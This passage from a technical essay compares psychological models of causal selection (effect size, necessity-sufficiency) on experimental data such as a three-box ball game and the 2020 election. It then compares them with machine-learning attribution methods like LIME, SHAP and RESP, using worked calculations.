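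One result once seemed to favour the necessity-sufficiency model, which had implied that breaking a rule raises a person's rating more when the other person has broken one too. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, found the same interaction with about 3,000 people for objects that are supposed to work in a certain way. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the effect size formula with s = 0 implies the opposite, since a rare candidate's gain over a common one is 0.26 when the other event is common and 0.20 when it is rare. With s = 0.73, the gains are 0.25 and 0.38, so both models imply the interaction. Two-event cases are therefore poor at telling the models apart, and Quillien and Lucas built games with more inputs.

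### The three-box game, calculated

In the three-ball win, with s = 0.73, the imagined chances of a coloured ball are 0.7435 for the low box, 0.865 for the middle box and 0.9865 for the high box. The effect size of the middle draw then takes four lines:

chance of winning with a coloured middle ball = 1 − 0.2565 × 0.0135 = 0.9965

chance of winning with a black middle ball = 0.7435 × 0.9865 = 0.7335

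chance of winning overall = 0.865 × 0.9965 + 0.135 × 0.7335 = 0.9610

κ = √[(0.865 × 0.135) / (0.9610 × 0.0390)] × (0.9965 − 0.7335) = 1.765 × 0.2630 = 0.46

The first line is the chance that the other two balls are not both black, and the second is the chance that both are coloured. The same steps give 0.33 for the low draw and 0.19 for the high one.

The necessity-sufficiency model fits best with s = 0.15. No single draw was necessary in the three-ball win, so each score is sampling propensity times sufficiency. The score is 0.9575 × 0.614 = 0.59 for the high draw and 0.1925 × 0.960 = 0.18 for the low draw. The table shows all the scores beside the average ratings, and also includes the effect size model with s = 0.

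| Round | Draw | People, 1 to 9 | Effect size, s = 0.73 | Necessity-sufficiency, s = 0.15 | Effect size, s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-ball win | Low | 5.52 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Three-ball win | Middle | 6.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Three-ball win | High | 5.12 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Two-ball win | Low | 7.65 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| Two-ball win | Middle | 6.36 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

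Only the first of the three models puts the draws in the right order within both rounds. In the three-ball win, the imagined low ball is often black and the imagined high ball almost always coloured, so the middle ball decides those rounds. After the two-ball win, people imagine many rounds in which the high ball is black again. The player then needs both of the others, and the low ball becomes the bottleneck. (The black ball itself scores −0.32, since it made a win less likely, but the study did not ask about it.)

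In the three-ball win, the necessity-sufficiency model scores the high draw as the main cause, but people rated it lowest, though the difference from the low draw was not statistically reliable (p = 0.18). With s = 0, the effect size model's scores don't depend on what the player drew, so they are the same for both rounds.

Quillien and Lucas report correlations with the average ratings of 0.99, 0.67 and 0.25 for the three models. A correlation based on only five averages is easy to inflate, and the researchers chose each s partly to fit these ratings. The order of the draws is better evidence, because they registered both predictions in advance and the effect size model puts the right draw first in both rounds for any s above about 0.4.

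The ratings come from 191 people for the three-ball win and 197 for the two-ball win. They exclude another 154 people who failed an extra question about the boxes' probabilities, but including them hardly changed the averages. Both groups practised on the same boxes yet named different draws, so their answers can't be explained just by their learning in the ten practice rounds which box tended to go with winning.

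### Four boxes, two colours and a pinball table

Quillien and Lucas's first study tested a case in which an event was rare but not necessary. A player draws from four boxes and needs three coloured balls. Two boxes have 1 coloured ball in 10 and two have 9 in 10. The player gets four coloured balls, so would still have had enough if any one of them had been black. With the same values of s as before, the effect size model gives the rare draws 0.43 and the common ones 0.22, while the necessity-sufficiency model gives them 0.20 and 0.32. Thirty-seven people rated the rare draws higher, at 6.45 against 5.35. The sample was small, but the difference was clear (p < 0.001), and the necessity-sufficiency model can't predict it with any value of s.

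That model did better in the third study, with 545 people. One box held orange balls (95% of its contents) and two held purple ones (90% and 5%). The rest were black. The player needed at least one orange ball and one purple ball. When all three draws succeeded, people rated orange highest, at 7.44, then the common purple at 6.17 and the rare purple at 4.11. When the common purple draw failed, they rated the rare purple higher than orange, at 7.57 against 6.95.

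With their best-fitting values of s, both models get the order within each round right, but with s = 0 the effect size model gets it wrong in both rounds. The necessity-sufficiency model also predicts how ratings compare across the two rounds, and its correlation with the average ratings was 0.98, compared with 0.80 for the effect size model. The two models fit the individual ratings almost equally well.

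The fourth study used short films of a pinball game. A flipper at the top sends a ball left or right, where a second flipper directs it into a bucket, which wins the game, or off the screen. When the ball went right and won, the left flipper never touched it, but its direction still affected the judgments of the 357 participants. They agreed much more that the player won because the top flipper had sent the ball right when the left flipper pointed away from its bucket (7.11) than when it pointed towards the bucket (4.95), in which case the ball would have won whichever way the top flipper sent it.

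People gave slightly higher ratings when the left flipper usually pointed away from the bucket (6.10) than when it usually pointed towards it (5.91), and only the effect size model had predicted this. These results are hard to reconcile with the view, held by some philosophers and psychologists, that causing something means transferring force to it, because the left flipper transferred none.

In *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* (2025), O'Neill, Henne and colleagues studied cases where one event stops another from preventing an outcome. Mike knocks over a bottle in a bar, Jack is about to catch it, and Peter pushes Jack, so the bottle falls and spills. The spill depends on both Mike and Peter, but people usually name Mike as the cause. On both models, Peter's push matters only if Jack tries to catch the bottle, so it should count for more when Jack's attempt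 was to be expected.

In the first experiment, 626 people gave ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. When Jack was slow and the bottle hard to reach, the average ratings were 0.80 for Mike and 0.53 for Peter. When Jack was a skilled juggler and the bottle was close by, they were 0.69 and 0.60. Another 2,086 people then each read one of five new stories. This time, the person in Peter's role was rated higher on average when the attempt was normal (0.82 against 0.67), and the two were rated about equally when it was abnormal. But the results varied considerably between stories. When the attempt was abnormal, readers of one story strongly favoured the person in Mike's role, while readers of another strongly favoured the person in Peter's. The results support the general idea of imagined alternatives better than either formula.

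Quillien and Lucas tested whether two looser rules for drawing alternatives would do as well as Lucas and Kemp's. Under one, people either copy the whole actual event or redraw everything. Under the other, they keep only the wins and losses that differ least from what happened. The effect size model could not reproduce the ratings in the second, third and fourth studies with either rule. The results therefore depend on how people trade off an alternative's probability against its closeness to the facts, as well as on their preference for both.

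### Nine earlier studies and one election

These games came from the researchers who favoured the effect size model, so data from other laboratories are a useful check. Quillien and Lucas reanalysed nine earlier data sets, most of them collected elsewhere, and their model fitted all nine well. In the team games that Lagnado, Zultan and colleagues had used to study blame and responsibility, it predicted ratings slightly better than a model designed for that purpose, which combined pivotality with a measure of how much the team needed each player beforehand. But the necessity-sufficiency model and the effect size model with s = 0 also fitted the nine data sets well, because the older experiments had too few inputs to distinguish the models.

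One of the nine, *Causal judgment in the wild* (2022), took place outside the laboratory. Quillien and Barlev surveyed 207 politically informed Americans four weeks after the 2020 presidential election. For each of the 26 states that the study counted as wins for Joe Biden, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed that he won the presidency *because* he won that state.

Calculating the scores requires the probability of every way the election could have gone, which news organisations had already estimated. FiveThirtyEight had published 40,000 simulated elections and *The Economist* 80,000. In each simulation, Quillien and Barlev changed the result in one state, held the others fixed, and checked whether the presidency changed hands. They held the others fixed because states tend to swing together, so a plain correlation between a state's result and the national outcome would include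 the effects of similar states.

The scores correlated at 0.77 with people's average ratings, whichever forecast supplied the simulations. Georgia scored high because it had 16 electoral votes and Biden had only a 58% chance of winning there. California has far more votes, but he lost it in few simulations. People rated Wisconsin as more of a cause than California, although Wisconsin has less than a fifth as many electoral votes.

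Responsibility in Chockler and Halpern's sense, which ignores probabilities, had a correlation of only 0.36 with the ratings. The necessity-sufficiency model's correlation was 0.62 or 0.57, depending on the forecast. It could be scored on only 12 or 21 states, because its sufficiency term requires simulations in which Biden lost both the state and the presidency, and there were hardly any of these for safe states. On those same states, the effect size model's correlations were 0.74 and 0.75.

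The effect size scores still predicted the ratings after Quillien and Barlev controlled for Biden's chance of winning each state and for its electoral votes, which suggests that people were not simply naming close states or big ones. Politics had little effect on the order of the states. Trump voters gave lower ratings overall, but their averages correlated at 0.97 with those of Biden voters.

The study is good evidence that people track something like an effect size in a complicated case. It doesn't test the stability parameter, because it drew its alternatives from the forecasts alone, without favouring those closer to the actual result. Participants also varied a lot, which the averages don't show, as in Morris and colleagues' game. For the typical participant, the correlation with the model was 0.55.

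### Where the models fall short

Neither score can be used to tell whether something was a cause at all. When Suzy's rock reaches the bottle before Billy's, the effect size model still gives Billy's throw a positive score, because in some imagined situations his rock would have made the difference. Quillien concludes that the model needs to be combined with a theory like Halpern and Pearl's, which can rule out Billy's throw before the scoring.

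Another difficulty is that estimates of the stability parameter vary. The best value was 0.53 for Lucas and Kemp's own data, 0.77 for an earlier data set, and 0.73 for Quillien and Lucas's games. *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimated it separately for each person and found a median of only 0.26, with a few people above 0.75 and others close to 0. So 0.73 describes average ratings in one family of games, and there is no reason yet to treat it as a constant of human thinking.

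Rehder and colleagues taught 47 students how four hormones in mice affect one another. Hormone A usually produces B, and B and C can each produce D. Each student then answered 56 questions about what is likely, what would have been likely if a mouse had been different, and which hormone was responsible for D. The researchers compared four models, all of which used the effect size score for the responsibility questions. Lucas and Kemp's rule fitted best for about 40% of students. A new model, in which people start from what happened and take a limited number of random steps away from it, fitted best for another 29%. About a fifth of students seemed to ignore what had actually happened.

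The predictions of the two best models had correlations of about 0.95 with the average answers, but neither model fit all the data. When a mouse had all four hormones, students rated A as more of a cause of D than either model predicted, although A acts only through B. When a mouse lacked B, students seemed to assume that it would still have lacked B if C had been absent too, whereas the models allowed B to vary. For individual students, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings of causes averaged 0.73.

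People in all these experiments knew everything that had happened, which is rare in ordinary life. Droop, Quillien and Bramley, in *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025), left some of the causes for people to infer. In one story, a contestant in a cookery show passes if she completes a dish, either a main course or a dessert, and the judges like it. Participants learn that she completed both and passed, but not which dish the judges liked. They then choose one event as the explanation.

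The 284 participants chose an unobserved event 61.2% of the time. This figure alone means little, because four of the six answers that made sense named an unobserved event. But participants chose such events more often than a model that combined inference with effect size scores. That model did worse than a simpler one without causal selection, which chose among the actual causes by how likely each was to have happened. However, when both dishes were complete and the contestant passed, people preferred the rarer of the two observed events. This suggests abnormal inflation, which the simpler model cannot explain.

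Droop and colleagues suggest that people mention what they had to work out because this saves the listener the effort. If they are right, people choosing a cause to tell somebody do not simply report the one with the highest score.

### What selecting a cause might be for

Quillien argues that people select causes that are *portable*, meaning they would lead to the same outcome in many other circumstances. Checking whether a cause is portable requires varying the circumstances as well as the cause. This would explain why people imagine many alternatives when the but-for test requires only one.

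The idea also fits the finding that people rate someone as more of a cause of an outcome if they intended it. Suppose a boy breaks a vase with a football. If he meant to, he would have adjusted his aim if the vase had stood a little to the left, so his kick and the breakage occur together across many imagined alternatives. If it was an accident, a small change would have saved the vase. But a wish to blame the boy would have the same effect on the ratings, so this finding doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

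Portable causes could be useful for predicting, explaining or acting. Quillien argues that someone who wants to change an outcome but doesn't know the exact state of everything else should generally intervene on the cause with the largest effect size. The three-box game shows why this argument is appealing, but also complicates it. Suppose somebody could fix the colour of one ball before a new round.

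| Box | Chance of winning if its ball must be coloured | Chance of winning if its ball must be black | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.975 | 0.475 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 0.9525 | 0.0475 | 0.905 |
| High | 0.525 | 0.025 | 0.5 |

The best way to make the player win is to make the low ball coloured, and the best way to make the player lose is to make the high ball black. The middle box is a close second for both, so it is a sensible box to remember for someone who doesn't yet know which result they will want. It is also the box people picked after the three-ball win.

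After the two-ball win, however, they picked the low draw, even though the boxes and the chances in any later round were the same. If people selected causes only to guide future action, the round they had just watched should not have changed their choice. Quillien and Lucas accept that these judgements probably also convey what was special about the particular case, and that nobody has yet worked out how best to combine the two kinds of information. Woodward likewise thinks the aim of finding the best intervention fits much of the evidence on selection, but perhaps not all of it.

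## Sampling alternatives for a machine-learning model: what attribution and counterfactual methods compute

Software that explains a machine-learning model runs the model on altered inputs. Someone must choose where the replacement values come from and how to turn the resulting outputs into a number for each feature. A theory of how people select causes involves the same two choices.

The feature attribution methods LIME and SHAP date from 2016 and 2017. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, still lists both among the core methods, but describes a field with conflicting metrics, failed sanity checks and no agreement on what a correct explanation is. In Karimi's view, the true causal model of the system determines which explanation is correct. The three-box game is a good test of this idea because we know its causal model completely.

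### LIME: a straight line fitted near the case

LIME makes many random variants of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to variants close to the original. A feature's score is its coefficient in that formula.

For the game, we can draw the variants from the boxes themselves and halve a variant's weight for each ball that differs from the actual draw. Halving is an arbitrary choice. Since the boxes are independent, each coefficient is then the difference that a coloured ball makes to the weighted chance of winning, which is the chance that exactly one of the other two balls is coloured. In the three-ball win, the weighted chances of a coloured ball are 0.095 for the low box, 0.667 for the middle box and 0.974 for the high box, so the middle draw scores

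0.095 × 0.026 + 0.974 × 0.905 = 0.88.

The low draw scores 0.34 and the high draw 0.63. In the two-ball win, the low draw scores 0.37, the middle draw 0.83 and the black ball from the high box −0.63.

LIME therefore ranks the middle draw first in both rounds, while people rank it first only after the three-ball win. Changing the weights doesn't make LIME match people in both rounds. If each changed ball divides a variant's weight by less than 19, the middle draw still comes first in both. If it divides the weight by more than 19, the low draw comes first in the two-ball win, as it does for people, but the high draw comes first in the three-ball win.

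### SHAP: sharing out the difference from the average

SHAP borrows a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The features are the players, and the payoff is the gap between the model's output for this input and its average output. Let v(S) be the expected output when the features in the set S keep their actual values and the rest take values from a background distribution. With n features, the score of feature i is

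φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. One can think of the features arriving one at a time, in random order, and switching from a random value to the actual one. A feature's score is the average change in the expected output when it arrives.

In the three-box game, v(S) is the chance of winning if the player keeps the draws in S and draws the other balls again.

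| Draws kept | v(S), three-ball win | v(S), two-ball win |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| low | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| middle | 0.9525 | 0.9525 |
| high | 0.525 | 0.025 |
| low and middle | 1 | 1 |
| low and high | 1 | 0.5 |
| middle and high | 1 | 0.05 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

With three features, a draw arrives first in a third of the orders, last in another third, and second in the rest, which divide equally between the two draws that could have come before it. The low draw's score is therefore

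three-ball win: ⅓(0.975 − 0.5) + ⅙(1 − 0.9525) + ⅙(1 − 0.525) + ⅓(1 − 1) = 0.245

two-ball win: ⅓(0.975 − 0.5) + ⅙(1 − 0.9525) + ⅙(0.5 − 0.025) + ⅓(1 − 0.05) = 0.562.

The same steps give scores of 0.234 and 0.326 for the middle draw, and 0.020 and −0.388 for the high draw. In each round the three scores add up to 0.5, because the player won that round and wins half the time on average.

The black ball has a negative score because it made winning less likely. A cause can work against an outcome, and the effect size model of human judgement also gives this ball a negative score, −0.32. Negative scores are therefore weak evidence that SHAP has no causal meaning, though *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (Bertossi, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports some in real data and mentions them when arguing for that conclusion. A better reason to doubt SHAP's causal meaning is that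 its best-known guarantee covers only how credit is divided among the inputs. Once v is fixed, Shapley's rule is the only one that meets a short list of fairness conditions, but those conditions don't determine the background distribution that v depends on.

### Three distributions for the missing features

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) attributes much of the variety among SHAP algorithms to this choice and lists three popular options. The original version draws values for the missing features from their ordinary distribution, regardless of the kept values. A conditional version draws them from cases that share the kept values. The interventional version, often called causal SHAP, draws them from the distribution they would have if somebody *set* the kept features to those values, which requires a causal model of the features.

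*Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) illustrates the difference between conditional and causal SHAP with an ice cream business. Shark attacks and ice cream sales are both high in the same half of all months, and profit depends only on sales. In a good month, conditional SHAP gives shark attacks a score of ¼, because knowing about them reveals that sales were high. Causal SHAP gives them 0, because causing more shark attacks would not increase sales.

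When one feature copies another, a causal method may credit either one, depending on the question. *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) describes a video platform with an original video and an unauthorised copy. Because the two are identical, a purely statistical method might divide the credit equally, but Gao and Zhao would give it all to the original's creator. If a model uses only the column of data about the copy, however, editing the column about the original would not change the model's output. The copy therefore gets all the credit if the question is which input affects that output.

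The boxes in the game do not influence one another, so the three distributions are the same and all these versions of SHAP give the scores above.

### Counterfactual Shapley values

Causal SHAP can give a nonzero score to an input that had no effect on a person's outcome, as Lee and colleagues show with a flu vaccine. Suppose that 90% of people catch flu only if they are unvaccinated, 1% catch it either way, and the rest never do. A vaccinated woman who catches flu must belong to the 1%, so the vaccine had no effect on whether she caught it. But if one person in ten is vaccinated, both conditional and causal SHAP give her vaccination a score of −0.81, because they average over the whole population without using her illness to infer which group she is in.

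The counterfactual Shapley value starts from the actual case instead. It infers what it can about the unobserved circumstances from everything that happened, replaces a set of features with values from a randomly chosen member of the population, and records how much the outcome changes. It then divides these changes among the features by Shapley's rule. The vaccine gets 0. For a single yes-or-no cause and a yes-or-no outcome that both occurred, the score is

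Pr(x′) × PN(x, y),

where Pr(x′) is the probability of the cause being absent, and PN is the probability that the outcome would then not have happened, given that both did. A rare cause scores higher than a common one with the same PN.

In the three-box game, nothing is hidden, so the counterfactual Shapley values are the same as SHAP's. SHAP starts from a random round and restores the actual draws one by one, while the counterfactual method starts from the actual round and replaces them. Averaging over every order makes the totals equal.

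Lee and colleagues require a good attribution method to satisfy *causal normality*, a formal version of Kahneman and Miller's observation that people prefer abnormal causes. Take two models, A and B, in which X has the same effects on the outcome Y. Let x′ be any replacement for X, and z′ any setting of the other features. X is the more abnormal cause in A if

Y falls when x′ replaces X, given z′ ⟹ P_A(x′) ≥ P_B(x′)

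Y does not fall when x′ replaces X, given z′ ⟹ P_A(x′) ≤ P_B(x′)

with a strict difference for at least one x′. The score of X must then be higher in A than in B. In other words, X should score higher when it could more easily have taken a value that lowered the outcome.

Read strictly, the condition covers very little. It applies to every z′, so a replacement that matters in some settings but not in others must have the same probability in both models. Every draw in the three-box game matters in only some settings, as do most features of most models, and in these cases the condition requires nothing. The idea behind it also conflicts with abnormal deflation, in which people rate a rare event *lower* when another event would have been enough.

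The method's other two requirements are less controversial. A feature that could not have mattered must get a score of 0, and a feature whose influence some method of this kind could detect should almost always get a nonzero score. According to Lee and colleagues' comparison, only their own method meets all three requirements. They list LIME as meeting the zero-score requirement, although in one of their examples, about sleep and exam results, LIME gives a nonzero score to something that made no difference.

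The scores were also tested on image classifiers. In one test, the colour of a handwritten digit was a strong clue to which digit it was, except that every zero was white. One classifier saw the colours and the other saw only greyscale images. Conditional SHAP gave both classifiers the same scores. Causal SHAP gave them different scores but still credited colour when the first classifier recognised a white zero, whereas the range of possible counterfactual values for a zero always included 0. The scores in these tests were judged against what an engineer would expect, which is reasonable for finding faults but doesn't show that the scores match how people select causes.

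The new method's main drawback is the information it needs. Lee and colleagues prove that if all the variables are yes-or-no, records of which values occur together cannot by themselves narrow the possible range of a counterfactual Shapley value. Narrowing it requires experiments or causal assumptions.

### Scores for necessity and sufficiency

SHAP combines the questions of whether a feature is necessary for a model's output and whether it is sufficient, which other methods treat separately. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) defines a score for each. The *necessity* score α, in the version that fits counterfactual explanations, measures how often the output changes when only that feature changes. The *sufficiency* score β measures how often the output stays the same when the feature is fixed and all the others change.

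They use a model that outputs 1 if

0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≥ 0.5.

When all three features are 1, the total is 0.6. Only x₁ changes the output when turned off alone, so it is necessary. But it isn't sufficient, because it contributes only 0.4. Ideally an explanation would name a feature that is both necessary and sufficient, but even this small model has none.

If replacements come from the boxes, no draw was necessary in the three-ball win, so α is 0 for every draw. In the two-ball win, redrawing the low ball loses the game with probability 0.95 and redrawing the middle ball with probability 0.5. The values of β are already in the rows of SHAP's table where the player keeps one draw. Watson and colleagues prove that, in general, v(S) measures how sufficient the features in S are, so a SHAP score is the average amount a feature adds to sufficiency.

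Mothilal and Tan used α and β to check LIME and SHAP on data sets about income and credit. The features that the two methods ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient. In two of the three data sets, altering features outside the top three changed the output more easily than altering any one of the top three. Explanations also differed by method for a model with over 200 features that predicted hospital admissions. LIME ranked the patient's main complaint highest, SHAP ranked demographic features highest, and a method that generates varied counterfactual explanations gave more importance to information from triage.

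Watson and colleagues define necessity differently, as the share of cases with the outcome in which the factor is present. They compare sufficiency and necessity to the precision and recall of a rule that predicts the outcome from the factor. Only 9.75% of winning rounds include a coloured ball from the low box, against 95.25% for the middle box and 99.75% for the high box. This measure favours factors that usually accompany a win, like the oxygen in a fire, so it ranks the high draw first in the three-ball win. In the two-ball win it ranks the middle draw first and the black ball last, since only 0.25% of winning rounds include a black ball from the high box. However, Watson and colleagues do not use the measure to rank single features. Their algorithm finds the smallest sets of features that are sufficient with at least a chosen probability, then reports how many of the cases with the outcome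 those sets cover. If that probability is set to 1, the algorithm returns the three pairs of draws in the three-ball win, as the Halpern-Pearl definition does.

### RESP: responsibility averaged over replacement values

Chockler and Halpern's responsibility measure requires only one replacement value that changes the outcome, however unusual that value is. In an example from Bertossi and colleagues, an American bank refuses a customer a loan but approves an otherwise identical customer born in Luxembourg. Birthplace passes the but-for test, yet it is a poor explanation, because the bank also refused nearly everyone else who differed from the customer only in birthplace.

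Their RESP score replaces the single value with an average. Let Γ be a set of other features that one changes first without altering the output, let e′ be the input after those changes, and let e″ be e′ with feature i drawn again from the background distribution. For an output of 1, the score is

RESP = [ f(e′) − E f(e″) ] / (1 + |Γ|).

The calculation uses the smallest Γ that makes the score nonzero. If there are several ways of making the changes, it uses the one that gives the highest score.

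In the two-ball win, Γ can be empty. Drawing the low ball again loses the game with probability 0.95, so the low draw scores 0.95. The middle draw scores 0.5, and the black ball scores 0 because no permitted change makes it matter. In the three-ball win, one other ball must turn black first, which halves every score:

low: (1 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.475

middle: (1 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.25

high: (1 − 0.95) / 2 = 0.025.

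Under the rule about the smallest Γ, a feature scores one in a million if changing it alone reverses the decision for one replacement value in a million, even if changing it would nearly always reverse the decision once another feature had changed.

On a credit-risk problem, Bertossi and colleagues compared RESP with an explanation that draws on the model's inner workings and found very similar results. They attribute the differences to the other explanation being based only on the applicant, not the population. The similarity is encouraging, but it doesn't show that RESP agrees with people.

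### Counterfactual explanations, and whether they convey causes

A counterfactual explanation gives an input with a different output rather than a score. Wachter and colleagues pioneered the search for the closest such input, which requires a measure of closeness. *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020) measures closeness by how few features change. Under this measure, the features that change in at least one closest input are exactly those with the highest responsibility. Bertossi's programs also accept constraints, which can rule out impossible changes, such as a loan applicant becoming younger.

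In the three-box game, the closest losing rounds change exactly the draws that the Halpern-Pearl definition counts as causes. These are any two draws together in the three-ball win, and either the low or the middle draw in the two-ball win. A method that also favors plausible inputs can choose the most probable of these rounds. It then selects the low and middle draws together in the three-ball win and the low draw alone in the two-ball win, as Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ordering does.

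A review by Chou and colleagues doubted whether counterfactual explanations convey causes. Baron replies that they convey causal information, but not reliably all of it. Identifying one cause of a model's output gives a person partial causal understanding. Full understanding requires identifying every cause and not mistaking anything else for one. Suppose a player learns only that he would have lost the three-ball round if the low and middle balls had been black. He might wrongly infer that the high ball did nothing, although it belongs to two of the three pairs that the definition counts as causes. He may also feel that he understands the result, but Baron stresses that this feeling is not evidence that he does.

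The best reply to this objection is that the problem comes from giving only one counterfactual. For a classifier with independent inputs, the Halpern-Pearl causes are the smallest sets of changes that alter the output, so a complete list of these sets includes every cause. This answers the objection in principle, but for a model with hundreds of features the list would be too long to read, and choosing a few entries to show people brings back the problem of causal selection. Baron proposes combining counterfactual explanations with a fuller analysis of what happens under interventions. People who only want a different decision next time may need neither the full list nor this analysis, since one change that they can make is enough.

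### The verdicts side by side

The table gives every method's results for the low, middle and high draws, in that order. The last draw in the two-ball win is the black ball.

| Method | Three-ball win | Ranked first | Two-ball win | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings, 1 to 9 | 5.52, 6.52, 5.12 | middle | 7.65, 6.36, not asked | low |
| Effect size model, s = 0.73 | 0.33, 0.46, 0.19 | middle | 0.66, 0.47, −0.32 | low |
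| Necessity-sufficiency model, s = 0.15 | 0.18, 0.55, 0.59 | high | 0.97, 0.89, not asked | low |
| Responsibility | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | tie | 1, 1, 0 | low and middle tie |
| Closest counterfactuals | any two draws | tie | low or middle | low and middle tie |
| Most probable of these | low with middle | low and middle tie | low | low |
| LIME, weight halved per change | 0.34, 0.88, 0.63 | middle | 0.37, 0.83, −0.63 | middle |
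| SHAP, causal SHAP and counterfactual Shapley values | 0.245, 0.234, 0.020 | low | 0.562, 0.326, −0.388 | low |
| Necessity (α) | 0, 0, 0 | tie | 0.95, 0.5, 0 | low |
| Sufficiency (β) | 0.975, 0.953, 0.525 | low | 0.975, 0.953, 0.025 | low |
| Necessity as a share of wins | 0.098, 0.953, 0.998 | high | 0.098, 0.953, 0.003 | middle |
| RESP | 0.475, 0.25, 0.025 | low | 0.95, 0.5, 0 | low |

Most of the methods match people's judgments about the two-ball win. In the three-ball win, SHAP and RESP rank the low draw first, though SHAP's margin is tiny. Only LIME and the effect size model rank the middle draw first, as people do.

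The participants rated a game of chance they had just played, not a classifier, and nobody asked them what an explanation of a program should contain, so these disagreements are not errors by the software. The table does count against a strong reading of Karimi's thesis. Karimi proves that the true causal model is enough to answer questions such as why a model made a particular decision, where a complete answer is whatever the causal model predicts. Here every method had the true equation and probabilities, but they still ranked the draws differently. A causal model can predict the result of any change, but it does not determine which changes to consider or how to weigh them.

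### Why the rankings differ

SHAP favours the low draw mainly because of how it scores features. When a feature has two possible values, its score is the probability that drawing it again gives the other value, multiplied by the average difference that the other value would make. For the three-ball win, these two numbers are as follows.

| Draw | Chance that a new draw is black | Average chance that this matters | SHAP |
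|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.95 | 0.258 | 0.245 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.468 | 0.234 |
| High | 0.05 | 0.408 | 0.020 |

The middle ball matters most often, but new draws from the low box are nearly always black, which puts the low draw slightly ahead. RESP has the same first factor. The effect size model instead multiplies by the candidate's standard deviation, which is small for draws that almost always or almost never succeed. LIME has no such factor, so the candidate's own rarity doesn't affect its score.

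Urbaniak and colleagues treat this factor as a nuisance in their 2026 method, which tests necessity and sufficiency together while holding chosen facts fixed. A replacement that equals the actual value tests nothing and dilutes the evidence of necessity, and they point out that drawing only *different* values avoids this. Restricting SHAP's draws in the same way would leave the third column of the table, where the middle draw ranks first. In the two-ball win, however, the low and middle draws would get 0.59 and 0.65, and the ranking would no longer match people's.

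Because of this factor, SHAP and RESP give higher scores to rarer events that helped cause the outcome, whatever the rule of the game. When either of two events would have been enough, people do the opposite and rate a rarer event as less of a cause. The next table shows cases in which two events both happened. One had a probability of 0.5, and the table gives the scores of the other when it is rare (0.1) and when it is common (0.9).

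| Method | Both needed: rare, common | Either enough: rare, common |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.675, 0.075 | 0.225, 0.025 |
| RESP | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.45, 0.05 |
| LIME, no weights | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Effect size model, s = 0 | 0.69, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.69 |

Only the effect size model reproduces both abnormal inflation and abnormal deflation. SHAP does match people's judgments in how a candidate's score depends on the probability of the other event. When the other event is rare, the candidate's score falls if both events are needed for the outcome and rises if either is enough. RESP scores don't depend on the other event's probability.

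The methods also differ in how close they stay to the actual case. RESP changes as few features as it can, while SHAP gives equal weight to every stage from redrawing all the features to redrawing only one. Bertossi and colleagues prove that, in a model with n features, the stage at which all the other features keep their actual values contributes 1/n of the necessity score for that single change. That fraction is 1/3 in the three-box game but 1/200 in a model with 200 features, so nearly all of a SHAP score then comes from inputs that differ from the real one in many features.

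Many of those inputs may be impossible. The simplest background distribution draws each feature separately from its own column of the data, so it might combine an age of 19 with 25 years in the same job. The model will still give an output for such a person, although it was trained on no one like that, and SHAP will count the result. Bertossi and colleagues call this the product distribution. They also consider the opposite extreme, which allows only the combinations in the data. RESP is meaningless under that distribution because it compares applicants who differ in exactly one feature, and the data rarely contain such pairs. SHAP works with the data alone, but computing it exactly for the product distribution is in general as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. They conclude that researchers still need distributions that are both realistic and practical to compute with.

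### Choosing a background distribution

The background distribution represents what the outcome is compared with, so it should fit the question. Lee and colleagues point out that "Why did the American economy grow by 2%?" has different answers depending on whether the questioner had expected 5% growth or is thinking of countries whose economies shrank. Watson and colleagues note that a loan applicant is less likely to ask why her credit score has its exact value than why it is below the lender's threshold, which suggests comparing her with people above the threshold. An auditor who wants to know what the program responds to can reasonably replace values that no applicant could change.

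Even in the three-box game, the choice of background alone can create or remove a ranking. These are the SHAP scores for the low, middle and high draws under each of three backgrounds.

| Background | Three-ball win | Two-ball win |
|---|---|---|
| The actual boxes | 0.245, 0.234, 0.020 | 0.562, 0.326, −0.388 |
| Every box half coloured | 0.167, 0.167, 0.167 | 0.333, 0.333, −0.167 |
| Black balls only | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

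The last row uses a single reference point, as when an image is compared with a blank one. It produces the same ties as responsibility because a single point contains no information about what is usual. If several backgrounds are defensible and the top feature depends on which one is used, the ranking reflects the choice of background at least as much as it reflects the model.

A small total is another warning sign. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over the background, so the total is close to 0 when the background cases all have the same outcome as this one. For example, an analyst might explain a win using only records of winning rounds. If the software draws whole rounds from the records, the total is exactly 0. If it draws each ball separately, the total is 0.045, because about one in 22 of the generated rounds is a loss.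 The records contain no losses, so the 0.045 comes entirely from rounds that combine balls from different games. Checking a sample of the generated inputs against the data would reveal this.

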